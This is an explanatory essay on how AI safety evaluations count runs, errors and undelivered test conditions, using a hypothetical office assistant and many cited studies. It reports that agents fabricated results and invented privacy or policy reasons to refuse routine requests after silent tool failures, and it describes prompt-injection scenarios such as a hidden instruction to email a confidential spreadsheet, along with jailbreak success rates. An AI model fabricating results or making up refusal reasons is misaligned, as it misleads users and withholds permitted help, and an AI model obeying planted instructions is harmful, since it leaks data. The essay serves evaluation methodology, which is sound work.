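# Denominators, errored runs and undelivered test conditions in AI safety evaluations

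## From scheduled runs to a published rate

In an AI safety evaluation, researchers put an AI model in a constructed situation and record whether it does something harmful. The model might work as an office assistant with access to email, face a list of dangerous questions, or write code on a machine that holds someone's passwords. Models do not behave the same way every time, so evaluators often repeat the test dozens of times and publish a rate, which is the number of attempts in which the model did something harmful divided by the number of attempts they counted.

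The numerator of that fraction depends on what counts as unsafe, and the denominator depends on which attempts are counted. Some attempts crash, and in others the model finishes its work without encountering the condition being tested. Including or excluding these attempts can nearly double a published rate with no change in the model's behavior.

### Runs, scenarios and cells

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model works as an office assistant that can read messages and send files. In material the assistant may read, the evaluators have hidden an instruction to email a confidential spreadsheet to an outside address. Sending the spreadsheet is the unsafe behavior.

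A *scenario* is one constructed situation of this sort, with its documents, tools and user request. The *test condition*, or payload, is the content whose effect the evaluators want to measure, here the hidden instruction. A *run* is one execution of the model on one scenario under one condition. Evaluators may also run the scenario under a second condition, such as one without the hidden instruction, to learn whether the model would have sent the file anyway. A *cell* is one combination of model, scenario and condition, with its own counts. Two models, three scenarios and two conditions make twelve cells.

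After each run, a *grader* decides whether the outcome was unsafe. The grader may be a script that checks the outgoing mail, a second model that reads the record, or a person. Teams use different terms. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a scenario a "task" and a run a "trial". It also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. This distinction matters for grading because an assistant can write that it has sent a file without having sent it.

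A *saturated scenario* is one in which nearly every run gives the unsafe outcome. A *dead scenario* is one in which a fault or the design makes the unsafe outcome impossible, whatever the model's disposition. Anthropic advises engineers that when a strong model scores 0% over many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. That advice concerns tests of ability, where a zero looks bad and so people investigate it. A dead scenario in a safety test also produces a zero, but it looks like good behaviour, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

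### The run ledger

Suppose the evaluators schedule 50 runs of one model in each of three scenarios, all with the hidden instruction. In scenario A, the instruction is in the email that the user wants summarised. In B, it is in an attachment, but a fault in the test software keeps the attachment out of the mailbox. In C, it is in a shared document that the assistant opens in only some runs.

An *errored run* is a run that ended without a usable outcome because of a fault in the infrastructure, the model's behaviour or the grader. All other runs are completed runs. A *delivered run* is a run whose records show that the test condition entered the model's context, the text the model had in front of it while it worked. A *run ledger* is a table that puts every scheduled run in exactly one outcome category:

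| Scenario | Scheduled | Errored | Completed, delivery not confirmed | Delivered, safe | Delivered, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 46 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| All | 150 | 14 | 58 | 26 | 52 |

The four outcome columns have to add up to the number of scheduled runs in every row. If they don't, runs have gone missing between the scheduler and the spreadsheet.

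Three teams could take this ledger and publish three different headline figures, all with 52 unsafe runs on top. A *pooled rate* is one rate computed from the summed counts of several scenarios, and the last column gives it for each choice of denominator:

| Denominator | A | B | C | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scheduled runs | 46/50 = 92.0% | 0/50 = 0% | 6/50 = 12.0% | 52/150 = 34.7% |
| Completed runs | 46/48 = 95.8% | 0/48 = 0% | 6/40 = 15.0% | 52/136 = 38.2% |
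| Delivered runs | 46/48 = 95.8% | 0/0, undefined | 6/30 = 20.0% | 52/78 = 66.7% |

Most of the jump from 38.2% to 66.7% comes from the broken scenario. Going from completed to delivered runs removes 58 runs from the denominator, 48 of them from B.

In every row, the pooled figure is more than 22 percentage points from the rate in any scenario. The model nearly always complied in A, never had the chance to in B, and complied in a fifth of the delivered runs in C. A better denominator does not solve this problem, which comes from pooling the scenarios.

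### Choosing a denominator means choosing a question

The first figure, 34.7%, is the *all-run rate*, the number of unsafe runs divided by the number of scheduled runs. It is suited to estimating how often harm occurs when the whole system runs, including the mailbox, the tools and anything else that can fail. This is useful to a company that deploys the assistant, because a hidden instruction that never arrives does no damage.

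The *delivered-only rate*, 66.7%, divides by the runs in which the records confirm delivery. It suits the narrower question of how often the model complies once it sees the test condition. A developer who wants to train the model to resist such instructions needs this figure, because runs in which the mailbox failed to deliver them don't show how the model responds to them.

The middle figure is harder to defend. It leaves out the crashes but keeps 58 runs with no evidence that the model saw the instruction, so it is a poor measure of both the system and the model. The all-run rate also needs some care, since it includes 50 harmless runs from Scenario B. That scenario failed because of a fault in the test software that a real mailbox presumably would not share, so the deploying company can learn nothing from those runs.

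Real evaluations show gaps of the same order. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports the rate of each hazard both over all runs and over the runs in which the relevant text reached the agent. For planted instructions, the text reached the agent in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. The bad behaviour occurred in 20.4% of the runs where the text arrived and 0.2% of the runs where it did not, which works out at about 11% of all runs. Both the 20.4% and the 11% are correct, but a reader who knows only one could misjudge the other by a factor of almost two.

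A full ledger lets readers compute whichever rate they need. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, published one for 6,560 runs. They tested five language models inside four harnesses (a harness is the software that supplies a model with its instructions, tools and permissions) on 328 scenarios with planted risks. Their categories were:

- 4,461 unsafe runs
- 356 safe runs in which the agent recognised the risk and acted against it
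- 1,072 safe runs in which the planted content reached the agent but the records showed no explicit defence
- 543 safe runs with neither an explicit defence nor confirmed contact
- 128 inconclusive runs, where missing records or failed execution ruled out a verdict

Unsafe runs make up 68.0% of all 6,560 runs and 75.75% of the runs in the first three categories. Each combination of model and harness ran each scenario only once, so every rate in the study is pooled.

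Narrowing the denominator does not change every rate equally, so it can reverse a comparison. Qwen3.7-Plus had 168 unsafe runs out of 328 (51.2%) in the Hermes harness and 152 out of 328 (46.3%) in Claude Code, which makes Claude Code look safer. The narrower denominator excludes runs that were inconclusive or safe without confirmed contact. There were 39 of these in Hermes and 78 in Claude Code, so the rates become 58.1% and 60.8%, and Hermes looks safer. A reader who saw only the two headline percentages could not have detected this reversal.

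A ledger also needs rules for assigning runs, preferably fixed before anyone has seen the results. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, pre-registered such rules in a frozen file. If a notice appeared on the screen but its image never reached the agent, the run does not count and the evaluators replace it. If an agent has a notice available and never opens it, the run counts. If an agent uses up its budget of 48 actions without succeeding, the run counts as a failure. It makes sense to treat the first two cases differently, because the agent lacks the information in both but is responsible for that only in the second.

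Errored runs need their own rule, because otherwise the software's default applies. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, describe passes through a security benchmark in which the model server rejected every request, yet the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

### Counting goals instead of runs

So far the unit of counting has been the run. Research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, often counts goals instead. A goal is a harmful request. Evaluators make up to K attempts at each goal on a list and count the goal as a success if any attempt works. The result is a share of goals rather than responses, though it is usually still called the attack success rate.

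The choice of K then does much of the work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although each attempt is no more effective than before. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that p is constant. These are strong assumptions, and they fail for attacks that learn from earlier attempts, but more attempts raise the chance of at least one success even without them.

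The same paper also measures the effect, using 50 harmful requests sent without a jailbreak to Llama 2-7B, an older open model. With one response per request, a model-based grader judged none of the 50 successful. With 100 responses per request, it judged half of them successful at least once. A cruder grader, which checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, went from 0% to 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent text. An informal manual check put the figure at roughly 42%. The rise is therefore probably real, but its size depends heavily on the grader, which has a hundred chances per request to mistake a failed attempt for a success.

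Comparing rates with different K can mislead. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each prompt, the 31% from a single response. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 392 attempts give at least one success 98% of the time. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Their general point applies to every rate in this field. A published rate estimates some defined quantity, and two rates can be meaningfully compared only if the quantities they estimate can be.

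An any-of-K rate also depends on how the successes are spread over the requests. If each of 50 requests succeeds on 2% of attempts, the average per-response rate is 2%. It is also 2% if one of the 50 always succeeds and the rest never do. With 90 attempts per request, the any-of-90 rate is about 84% in the first case and 2% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder effect of this kind in their experiment. As they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the single-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the any-of-49 rate climbed because more prompts had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one.

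Two of the office assistant's three scenarios, A and C, produced at least one unsafe run, so its any-of-50 rate is 2/3, or 66.7%. The delivered-only rate is coincidentally also 66.7%, so a reader given only that number could not tell which rate it was.

### Prompts without an answer

Simple question-and-answer tests, with no tools and no hidden documents, also have this problem. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, audited nine models on harmful prompts, with one response per prompt. One was VibeThinker-3B, a small model that its developers had tuned for reasoning. On the 1,200 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, 18.3% of its recorded answers were unsafe, but it had a recorded final answer for only 63.8% of the prompts. The other eight models each had one for at least 94%.

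Dividing by all the prompts instead, which counts each missing answer as safe, gives 140/1,200, or 11.7%. The small open models without reasoning training ranged from 10.8% to 21.8% on the same prompts, so 11.7% would place the model close to the best of them and 18.3% nearer the worst. Latif and colleagues rightly reject the lower figure as evidence of safer behaviour, because a missing answer is not a refusal. The higher figure is also incomplete, because it covers only the prompts the model finished, and those may differ from the others. The rate over all prompts could have been as high as about 48% if all 434 or so missing answers had been harmful, though that is unlikely.

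To partly make up for the gap, they also calculate a rate that counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so harmful help can appear there even if no final answer follows. They recommend reporting the answered-only rate together with the share of prompts answered.

### How common bare rates are

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, use the share of pass/fail outcomes as their main or only metric. The benchmarks typically report this share as a single number with no confidence interval. Readers need to know both its numerator and its denominator to interpret it. The review did not count how many benchmarks publish a ledger or state what happened to errored runs, so we can't tell from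 it how many of the 166 rates would change with a different denominator.

Yu and colleagues also object to calling such figures a "probability" and would prefer terms like "observed frequency". The wording matters because a single accuracy figure might stand for either of two things. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes how well a model does on one fixed set of test items from how well it would do across the larger population of similar items. For the office assistant, the first reading is a count of 52 unsafe runs out of 150 scheduled in these three scenarios. The second would require the three scenarios to resemble a fair sample of an office assistant's work, and one of the three is broken.

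## Runs that error: retry, exclude or score

Fourteen of the office assistant's 150 runs ended without a usable outcome, ten of them in Scenario C. The evaluators can retry them, exclude them from the denominator, or score them as they stand. The right treatment depends mainly on what went wrong.

### Sorting failures by cause

| Cause | Examples | Missing data or outcome? | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
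| Infrastructure | Crashed container, network timeout | Missing data | Run again and log the failed attempt |
| Model behaviour | Endless loop, exhausted budget, malformed tool call | Usually an outcome | Keep in the denominator under its own label |
| Provider block or empty reply | A content filter stops the response, or the reply arrives blank | Depends on whether the test is of the product or the model | Keep in the denominator and count separately |
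| Grader | Unreadable verdict, crashed scoring script | Missing verdict on an existing run | Grade the saved record again |

A container is the sealed-off software environment an agent works in. If it crashes because the host machine lost power, evaluators learn nothing about the model from the crash and still want to know what the model would have done.

An endless loop is different because nothing has broken. If the assistant in Scenario C keeps reopening the same folder until it runs out of steps, a real user would get the same result, so the run belongs in the denominator. A team that drops such runs reports only how the model behaves when it finishes. But the run shouldn't be scored as "safe" in the sense of having resisted the hidden instruction, because the assistant never refused to send the spreadsheet, even though it didn't send it.

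The "usually" in the table allows for failures that the evaluators caused. Exhausted budgets and malformed calls are faults of the test if the evaluators set a budget too small for the task or never explained the tool format to the model. Timeouts are especially hard to sort, because a slow network and a model that keeps working can both use up the time limit. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), partly addresses this. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes a limit on working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a rejected request, alongside the ordinary limit on clock time.

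A provider block occurs when the company that serves the model runs a filter that cuts off a harmful response. For a customer, the filter is part of the product and the block is a safe outcome, but it prevents a researcher from seeing what the model would have written. Blank replies are harder to interpret because their cause is often not recorded. A filter may have removed the text, the model may have ended its turn without writing anything, or its reasoning may have used up the token limit.

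Before an errored run is retried, excluded or scored, someone should read its record up to the point of failure. If the assistant emailed the spreadsheet at step 9 and the container crashed at step 12, the run is unsafe despite the crash. If the assistant had sent nothing by step 12, it might still have done so at step 15. An incomplete record can therefore establish an unsafe outcome but rarely a safe one. Teams that count the unsafe runs among the crashes and exclude the rest can inflate the unsafe rate, because they add to the numerator while removing mostly harmless runs from the denominator.

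### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical statisticians have had a similar argument. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, distinguishes missing data from intercurrent events. Missing data are values that would matter to the trial's question but that nobody collected, such as the blood pressure of a patient who moved away. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and change what a later measurement means, or whether it can exist. For example, a patient may switch to another drug, stop because of side effects, or die. Blood pressure readings cannot exist after a patient dies, so their absence does not count as missing data.

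Under the guideline, researchers decide what they want to estimate, and how each kind of intercurrent event enters into it, before they choose a statistical method. It describes five strategies, and four of them have close counterparts in AI evaluation:

| Strategy | In a trial | In an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final measurement regardless of the event | A tool times out, the model carries on, and the final outcome counts |
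| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome, for example by treating death as failure | An endless loop counts as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened without the event | Run again after a container crash |
| While on treatment | Use what was observed before the event | Score the record up to the crash |

The fifth strategy, principal stratum, covers only patients who would not have had the event under either treatment. In an evaluation, these would be runs that would have finished both with and without the hidden instruction. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a single run, so the strategy has little practical use here.

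The comparison with clinical trials works well for failures caused by the model. An agent stuck in a loop is like a patient who stops taking a drug because it makes them ill, and a trial that excluded such patients would make the drug look easier to tolerate than it is.

The term "missing data" fits infrastructure failures less well. The patient who moved away still has a blood pressure, but the rest of a crashed run never took place. In the guideline's terms, the crash is closer to an intercurrent event that evaluators handle with the hypothetical strategy. When they call it "missing data", they mean that they want the outcome the run would have had without the crash. Grader failures are the clearest case of missing data, because the run's record is complete and only the verdict is missing.

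Evaluators can also restart a run from identical files in a fresh container, while doctors cannot return a patient to the first day of treatment. The hypothetical strategy therefore mostly requires computing time in an evaluation, rather than the strong assumptions it requires in a trial. It still assumes that the crash was unrelated to what the model was doing.

### What exclusion assumes

The cost of getting that assumption wrong is easy to write down. Let e be the share of scheduled runs that errored, r_c the unsafe rate among completed runs, and r_e the unsafe rate that the errored runs would have shown had they finished. The rate over all scheduled runs would then have been

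r = (1 − e) × r_c + e × r_e.

A team that excludes errored runs publishes r_c, which misses r by

r_c − r = e × (r_c − r_e).

The error is zero if the errored runs would have produced the measured outcome at the same rate as the completed runs. Otherwise it grows with the share of runs that errored and with the gap between the two rates.

In Scenario C, e is 10/50 and r_c is 6/40. Each way of handling the ten errored runs amounts to a guess about how many of them would have been unsafe:

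| Treatment of the ten errored runs | Implied number unsafe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not unsafe | 0 | 6/50 = 12% |
| Exclude | 1.5 | 6/40 = 15% |
| Count as unsafe | 10 | 16/50 = 32% |

The top and bottom rows are also *worst-case bounds*. If the ten errored runs had finished, they could have added between zero and ten unsafe outcomes, so the all-run rate would have been between 12% and 32%. With U unsafe runs and E errored runs out of N scheduled, the bounds are U/N and (U + E)/N, which differ by the error share, E/N. Scenario A, with two errored runs, has bounds of 92% and 96%.

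These bounds can be wide because they make no assumption about why the runs failed. Suppose a second model completes all 50 runs of Scenario C and is unsafe in ten, or 20%. The first model's 15% on completed runs looks better, but 20% lies well inside its bounds. If four of its ten errored runs would have been unsafe, the two models' rates would be equal. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. It lets a reader judge whether 40% of the errored runs could plausibly have been unsafe when only 15% of the completed ones were.

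Knowing why the runs errored narrows the range. If six of the ten errored runs were loops that used up their budget without sending anything, their outcomes are known and only four are unknown. The bounds become 6/50 and 10/50, or 12% and 20%. These bounds cover only the uncertainty from errored runs. The result would vary by chance even if all fifty runs had completed, and that variation needs a separate interval.

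r_e and r_c could easily differ for ordinary reasons. For example, if opening the shared document in Scenario C can use enough memory to crash the container, most crashes will happen in runs that were about to encounter the hidden instruction.

### Eighty-four exclusions in a study of tool failures

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested what agents tell users when a tool fails silently. Singh built twelve simulated business tools, such as lookups for medical records and account balances. Each returned a response marked as successful that lacked the data the user had asked for. The response was an empty list, a null value, a record with most of its fields missing, or a "malformed" reply containing an unfamiliar error code. Four models each handled 30 routine requests under each of these four conditions, making 480 runs.

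A grader model sorted the final answers into three classes: those that admitted the tool had failed, those that fabricated a result, for instance by reporting "no transactions found" as a real finding, and those that invented a privacy or policy reason for not helping.

Singh excluded 84 of the 480 runs (17.5%). The agent reached the step limit in 66 of them and made a tool call that failed validation in the other 18. Of the excluded runs, 37 were in the malformed condition. Each condition had 120 runs, so Singh excluded 31% of the malformed runs and 13% of the others. Singh attributes the difference to the two Llama models, which tended to retry endlessly after an unfamiliar error code, and treats these loops as a separate kind of failure.

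The paper defends the exclusions on the grounds that the GPT models had none, so the comparison between models is not confounded. That count seems slightly off, since the paper's results list 117 valid runs out of 120 for GPT-4o-mini, and the per-model shortfalls of 0, 3, 24 and 57 add up to exactly 84. The larger problem is that exclusions distort a comparison between models when they affect some models and not others, so a lack of GPT exclusions would count against the paper's defence.

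Putting the excluded runs back in the denominator shows how much is at stake:

| Model | Valid runs out of 120 | Fabrication, valid runs | Fabrication, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 120 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 117 | 53.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 74.6% | 39.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest fabrication rate when only valid answers are counted, but the lowest when all runs are counted. Singh reads its 74.6% rate as a sign that smaller models are more prone to fabricate, which is fair as a description of the answers it gave. But its most common result was no valid answer, which happened in 57 of 120 runs. A fourth class for loops and invalid calls would have shown both how often the model fabricated and how often it failed to answer.

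The exclusions also changed the mix of conditions behind each rate. The GPT models fabricated most often when they received malformed replies, and the exclusions removed many of the Llama models' runs with such replies. If the Llama models respond to malformed replies in the same way, their rates on valid runs are too low relative to the GPT models' rates.

The study's main finding still holds. When Singh added a line about privacy and data security to the models' standing instructions, invented privacy or policy reasons rose from 1 in 396 valid runs to 15 in 380. The second count excludes 100 runs, all from the Llama models. Missing runs can't explain the increase, which also appears when all 480 runs in each condition are counted (from 0.2% to 3.1%) and in the two GPT models alone (from 0 of 237 valid runs to 10 of 240).

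### When the infrastructure failure depends on the model

The models clearly caused Singh's loops. When a container runs out of memory, the failure is often not purely an infrastructure fault, even though it looks like one. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. The engineers kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks fixed and varied only the computing resources, using six settings. Under the strictest setting, the software killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation, while the loosest setting had no cap.

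Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the allocation and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between the strictest setting and no cap, but not in proportion to the fall in errors. Up to three times the allocation, the change in score was within noise, because most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. From there to no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before.

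One task required fitting a statistical model. Some AI models began by installing a large set of standard data science packages, and under tight memory limits the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed well below the limit. The log shows the same memory error whatever the cause, but here the AI model's choice of method contributed to it.

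Almost none of the runs that crashed under the strictest setting would have succeeded otherwise, so excluding them would have inflated the score. If 5.8% of runs crash and all of them would have failed, exclusion raises a true success rate of 50% to 53.1%. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps smaller than 3 points, about the size of this increase, unless the setups are documented and matched. The effect of extra memory varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

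These are tests of ability, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a safety test. The same mechanism would apply there, possibly with worse consequences. An agent that tries to copy a large archive of confidential files may well hit a memory limit that an agent refusing to do so would not. Crashes would then affect unsafe runs in particular, and either excluding those runs or counting them as safe would make the model look safer than it is.

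### The retry rule

Retrying an errored run seems to avoid the problem because it replaces the missing result with a real one. Under the standard rule, the decision to retry may depend on whether the run finished, but never on what the model did.

The second half of the rule is meant to stop evaluators from retrying selectively, which is a common temptation. An evaluator sees a surprising unsafe result, finds a brief network fault in the log and runs the scenario again, but doesn't search the logs of safe runs for such faults. Each retry has a reason, but together they lower the measured rate of unsafe results. The person or script that decides on retries should therefore see the error code but not the outcome. The number of permitted attempts should be fixed in advance and be the same in every cell.

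Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, followed a rule of this kind. They tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries such as banking, checking whether the agent both got the right result and followed the required procedure. They retried a run only after a network failure, and runs with a wrong result, a breach of procedure or an exhausted budget all stayed in the rates. The paper states that its 840 published records, one per model and task, do not include every attempt.

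Even a retry rule that is followed consistently leaves a bias when a run's chance of finishing depends on the model's behaviour. Suppose 20 of every 100 attempts would be unsafe if they finished, but half of those crash, as do one in ten of the safe attempts. Ten unsafe and 72 safe attempts finish, so the unsafe rate among finishers is 10/82, or 12.2%, instead of 20%. A team that excludes the crashes reports 12.2%, and a team that retries every crash until it gets a result reports the same rate on average, because each slot ends up holding a draw from the attempts that finish. Retrying restores the sample size without removing the bias, and it hides the crashes because the results table shows every run as completed.

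UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug in an agent occurs only with certain inputs, retries give those inputs more attempts than the others and so a better chance of success. UK AISI advises checking afterwards whether retried samples gave different results from the rest, which requires software that records the failures. Inspect stores the original errors alongside the retried sample.

Other tools are designed more for convenience. Mistral's *Retry failed records* describes a function that reruns only the failed records and patches the original results in place. LangChain documents an option to skip logging errored runs; the user then reruns the missing examples and adds them to the same experiment. Both approaches save money during development, but anyone publishing a safety rate needs to keep the list of failed attempts before the clean results replace it.

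When a grader fails, the model's output already exists, so evaluators should keep it and repeat only the grading. Software does not always do this. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that in Inspect, if a request to the grader fails and the error reaches the scorer, the retry setting can rerun the entire sample, including the model's own work. If graders fail more often on harmful text, for instance because the grader's provider blocks it, these reruns would discard harmful outputs and give the model another chance to produce harmless ones.

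### How current tools and benchmarks count errors

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first errored sample, and UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* lists no retries as the default setting. A team that wants to carry on must choose how many errors to tolerate. From then on, Inspect's treatment depends on whose output failed:

- An answer in the wrong format, an empty reply or a detected refusal counts as incorrect and stays in the denominator.
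- A run that reaches its limit on time, tokens or messages is not an error. Inspect scores whatever exists at that point, nearly always as incorrect.
- When a provider's filter blocks a response, Inspect continues and scores what the agent produced, unless the team has chosen to treat blocks as errors.
- Errored samples and unreadable grader verdicts leave the denominator.

UK AISI gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one errored and one with an unreadable verdict. The accuracy is 1/2 because the errored and unreadable samples are excluded. If the error happened while the model was working, a team can instead have Inspect score the incomplete state. If that state is judged incorrect, the accuracy becomes 1/3.

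By default, Inspect averages repeated runs of a sample, which it calls epochs, before it calculates the metrics, so the summary can omit unscored runs. A sample with one correct epoch and one unscored epoch averages to 1.0, and the summary shows one scored sample and none unscored. If the evaluators entered Scenario C as one sample with 50 epochs and the grader failed on ten of them, the summary would show 15% and no unscored samples. The log keeps the individual verdicts, so evaluators can still build a run ledger from it.

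These defaults suit tests of ability, where a zero counts against the model. Many safety scorers give a 1 when an attack succeeds, so a zero means the attack failed. A model that replies with nothing, ignores the format or runs out of time then gets the same score as one that resisted the attack. The all-rejected passes that Bounite and Iklassov describe, which had a 0% attack success rate, are an example.

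The risk is similar in benchmarks that judge an attack by its effects. AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks that use hidden instructions, checks the state of a simulated environment after the agent's run. A run that crashes early leaves the environment untouched, so if the software grades it at all, the attack appears to have failed. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version, adds a bridge to Inspect and its options for handling errors. To show how they counted errored runs, evaluators therefore need to name the version and settings they used.

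Recent studies have settled on quite different rules:

| Source | Model doesn't finish or gives unusable output | Grader gives no usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (Inspect) | Incorrect, stays in the denominator | Leaves the denominator |
| Yu and colleagues (CXBENCH) | Stays in the denominator | An invalid grading rule raises an error, not a model failure |
| *Take It From Here* | Failure, in a fixed denominator | No rate until the grader works |
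| *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* | Failure | Failure |
| h4rm3l results | Dropped if the verdict is unclear | Dropped |

In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) set the strictest rules for errored runs. They tested whether coding agents can take over a half-finished project, using 37 tasks and six combinations of model and harness. If the agent fails to finish or submits nothing valid, it scores zero and the task stays in the denominator. If the test software fails, they publish no rate until they have repaired it and regraded the saved submission. A fixed denominator matters with so few tasks, because dropping seven unfinished runs would have raised the best combination's completion rate from 10.8% (4 of 37) to 13.3% (4 of 30).

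On measures where a high value is bad, Wang and colleagues give an unfinished run a 1 instead of a 0, so that no agent gains by failing to finish. As a result, the measures no longer match their names exactly. In the rate of unnecessary clarification, for example, a run that never started counts as if the agent had asked a needless question. The paper acknowledges that these rates include penalties for failure. Counting unfinished runs separately would also keep agents from looking better by failing to finish, and the rates would still measure what their names suggest.

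Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent each of 90 prompts to each model 100 times at the most predictable temperature setting. Any response, including gibberish, counted as a failure unless the grader labeled it safe and coherent. For the open model GPT-OSS 20B, harmful responses and failures to refuse made up 1.72% of all responses, and adding gibberish raised the failure rate to 7.82%. Google's small Gemma 3N produced no gibberish, so its rate stayed at 19.5%. Counting gibberish therefore reduced the ratio of Gemma's failure rate to that of GPT-OSS from 11.37 to 2.49.

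A company choosing a customer-service model may care about every unusable reply, while a safety researcher will want to know that nearly four fifths of the GPT-OSS failures were incoherent rather than harmful. The gibberish label also covers cut-off sentences, which can result from a length limit set by the evaluators. Broadwater helpfully published the rates under all three definitions of failure.

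The same study counted a missing grader verdict against the model. This rule is hard to justify in principle because it treats the grader's fault as the model's failure. The study reported that the fallback label appeared 0 times in 72,620 judgements. Publishing that count was more useful than debating the rule, because it showed that the rule had not affected the results.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* takes the opposite approach and drops verdicts that were unclear or empty. The dataset contains jailbreak results for six models, 113 attack programs and 50 harmful prompts, and a GPT-4 classifier decided whether each attack had worked. The full design would give 33,900 verdicts. The page reports that 100% of cells are observed, but each cell combines a model with a prompt, so presumably a cell counts as observed if any of its verdicts remain. Unclear verdicts are also unlikely to be missing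 at random, because responses that comply halfway are the hardest to classify. Dropping them leaves a rate based on the easy cases.

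## Checking that the test condition reached the model

Of the office assistant's 136 completed runs, 58 have no record confirming that the hidden instruction reached the model. These runs look normal because the assistant did its work and the grader marked them "safe".

### How a run can finish without testing anything

Sometimes the agent never opens the document that holds the payload. Asked for a project summary, for example, it may answer from the folder names or find the same facts in a different file. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2026) distinguishes content that a task depends on from content that an agent meets only incidentally, where it will not see a payload in every run.

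Where evaluators plant an instruction affects the result. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, planted an instruction to run a harmless script in a file inside open-source projects, then asked an agent to explain each project. With the file two folder levels down, the agent opened it in 86% of sessions and the attack succeeded in 38%. At three levels, the attack succeeded in 24%. The agent still complied in about 40% of the sessions in which it opened the file, so it must have opened it in only about 60% of sessions. At four levels, success fell to 8.5%, partly because the agent opened the file even less often. Someone who saw only the success rates might conclude that the model is more cautious in deep folders.

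The test software can also fail to insert the payload. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark whose software inserted a payload only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of 43 attack scenarios the field matched none of them, so the software inserted nothing and gave no error or warning. The runs went ahead with the shared environment's default content, which included one crude payload, and the software counted every run as an attack.

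The benchmark had reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which matches 27 of 43 scenarios. Only four scenarios received their own payload, so at least 23 of the 27 reported successes cannot have been responses to the attack the scenario described. The scoring software also inflated the rate by counting any use of the attacker's target tool as a success, even when the user's task required that tool. In Shaw's corrected version, the model opened the planted content in 41 of 43 scenarios and followed the instruction in none. Shaw could not work out how much of the drop came from delivery alone, because there were no responses to the undelivered payloads to rescore. Undelivered payloads usually make a model look too safe, but in this case the reported attack success rate was far too high.

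### The delivery gate step by step

A delivery gate is a rule that a run counts towards a stated rate only if its records confirm delivery. For the office assistant, it could work like this:

1. Before the first run, the evaluators write down what will count as delivery, such as a unique string beside the hidden instruction appearing in the text sent to the model. They also check the setup. Shaw's corrected software refuses to start if the payload's stated location does not exist, or if the payload sits in a file that the user's task will never touch.
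2. During the run, the harness saves a copy of each request at the moment it sends it to the model, in a place the agent cannot edit.
3. After the run, a script searches the saved requests and marks delivery as confirmed, ruled out or unknown. The script has no access to the grader's verdict. A person settles the unclear cases, also without seeing the verdict.
4. The evaluators put every confirmed run in the denominator of the delivered-only rate, whether it was safe or unsafe. The other runs stay in the ledger and in the all-run rate.

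The timing in step 2 matters because a record written when the evaluators plant the file shows only what they intended the model to see. A record inferred from the model's final answer is worse. A model that follows an instruction is more likely to leave traces of it than one that ignores it, so selecting runs this way would keep a larger share of unsafe runs than of safe ones.

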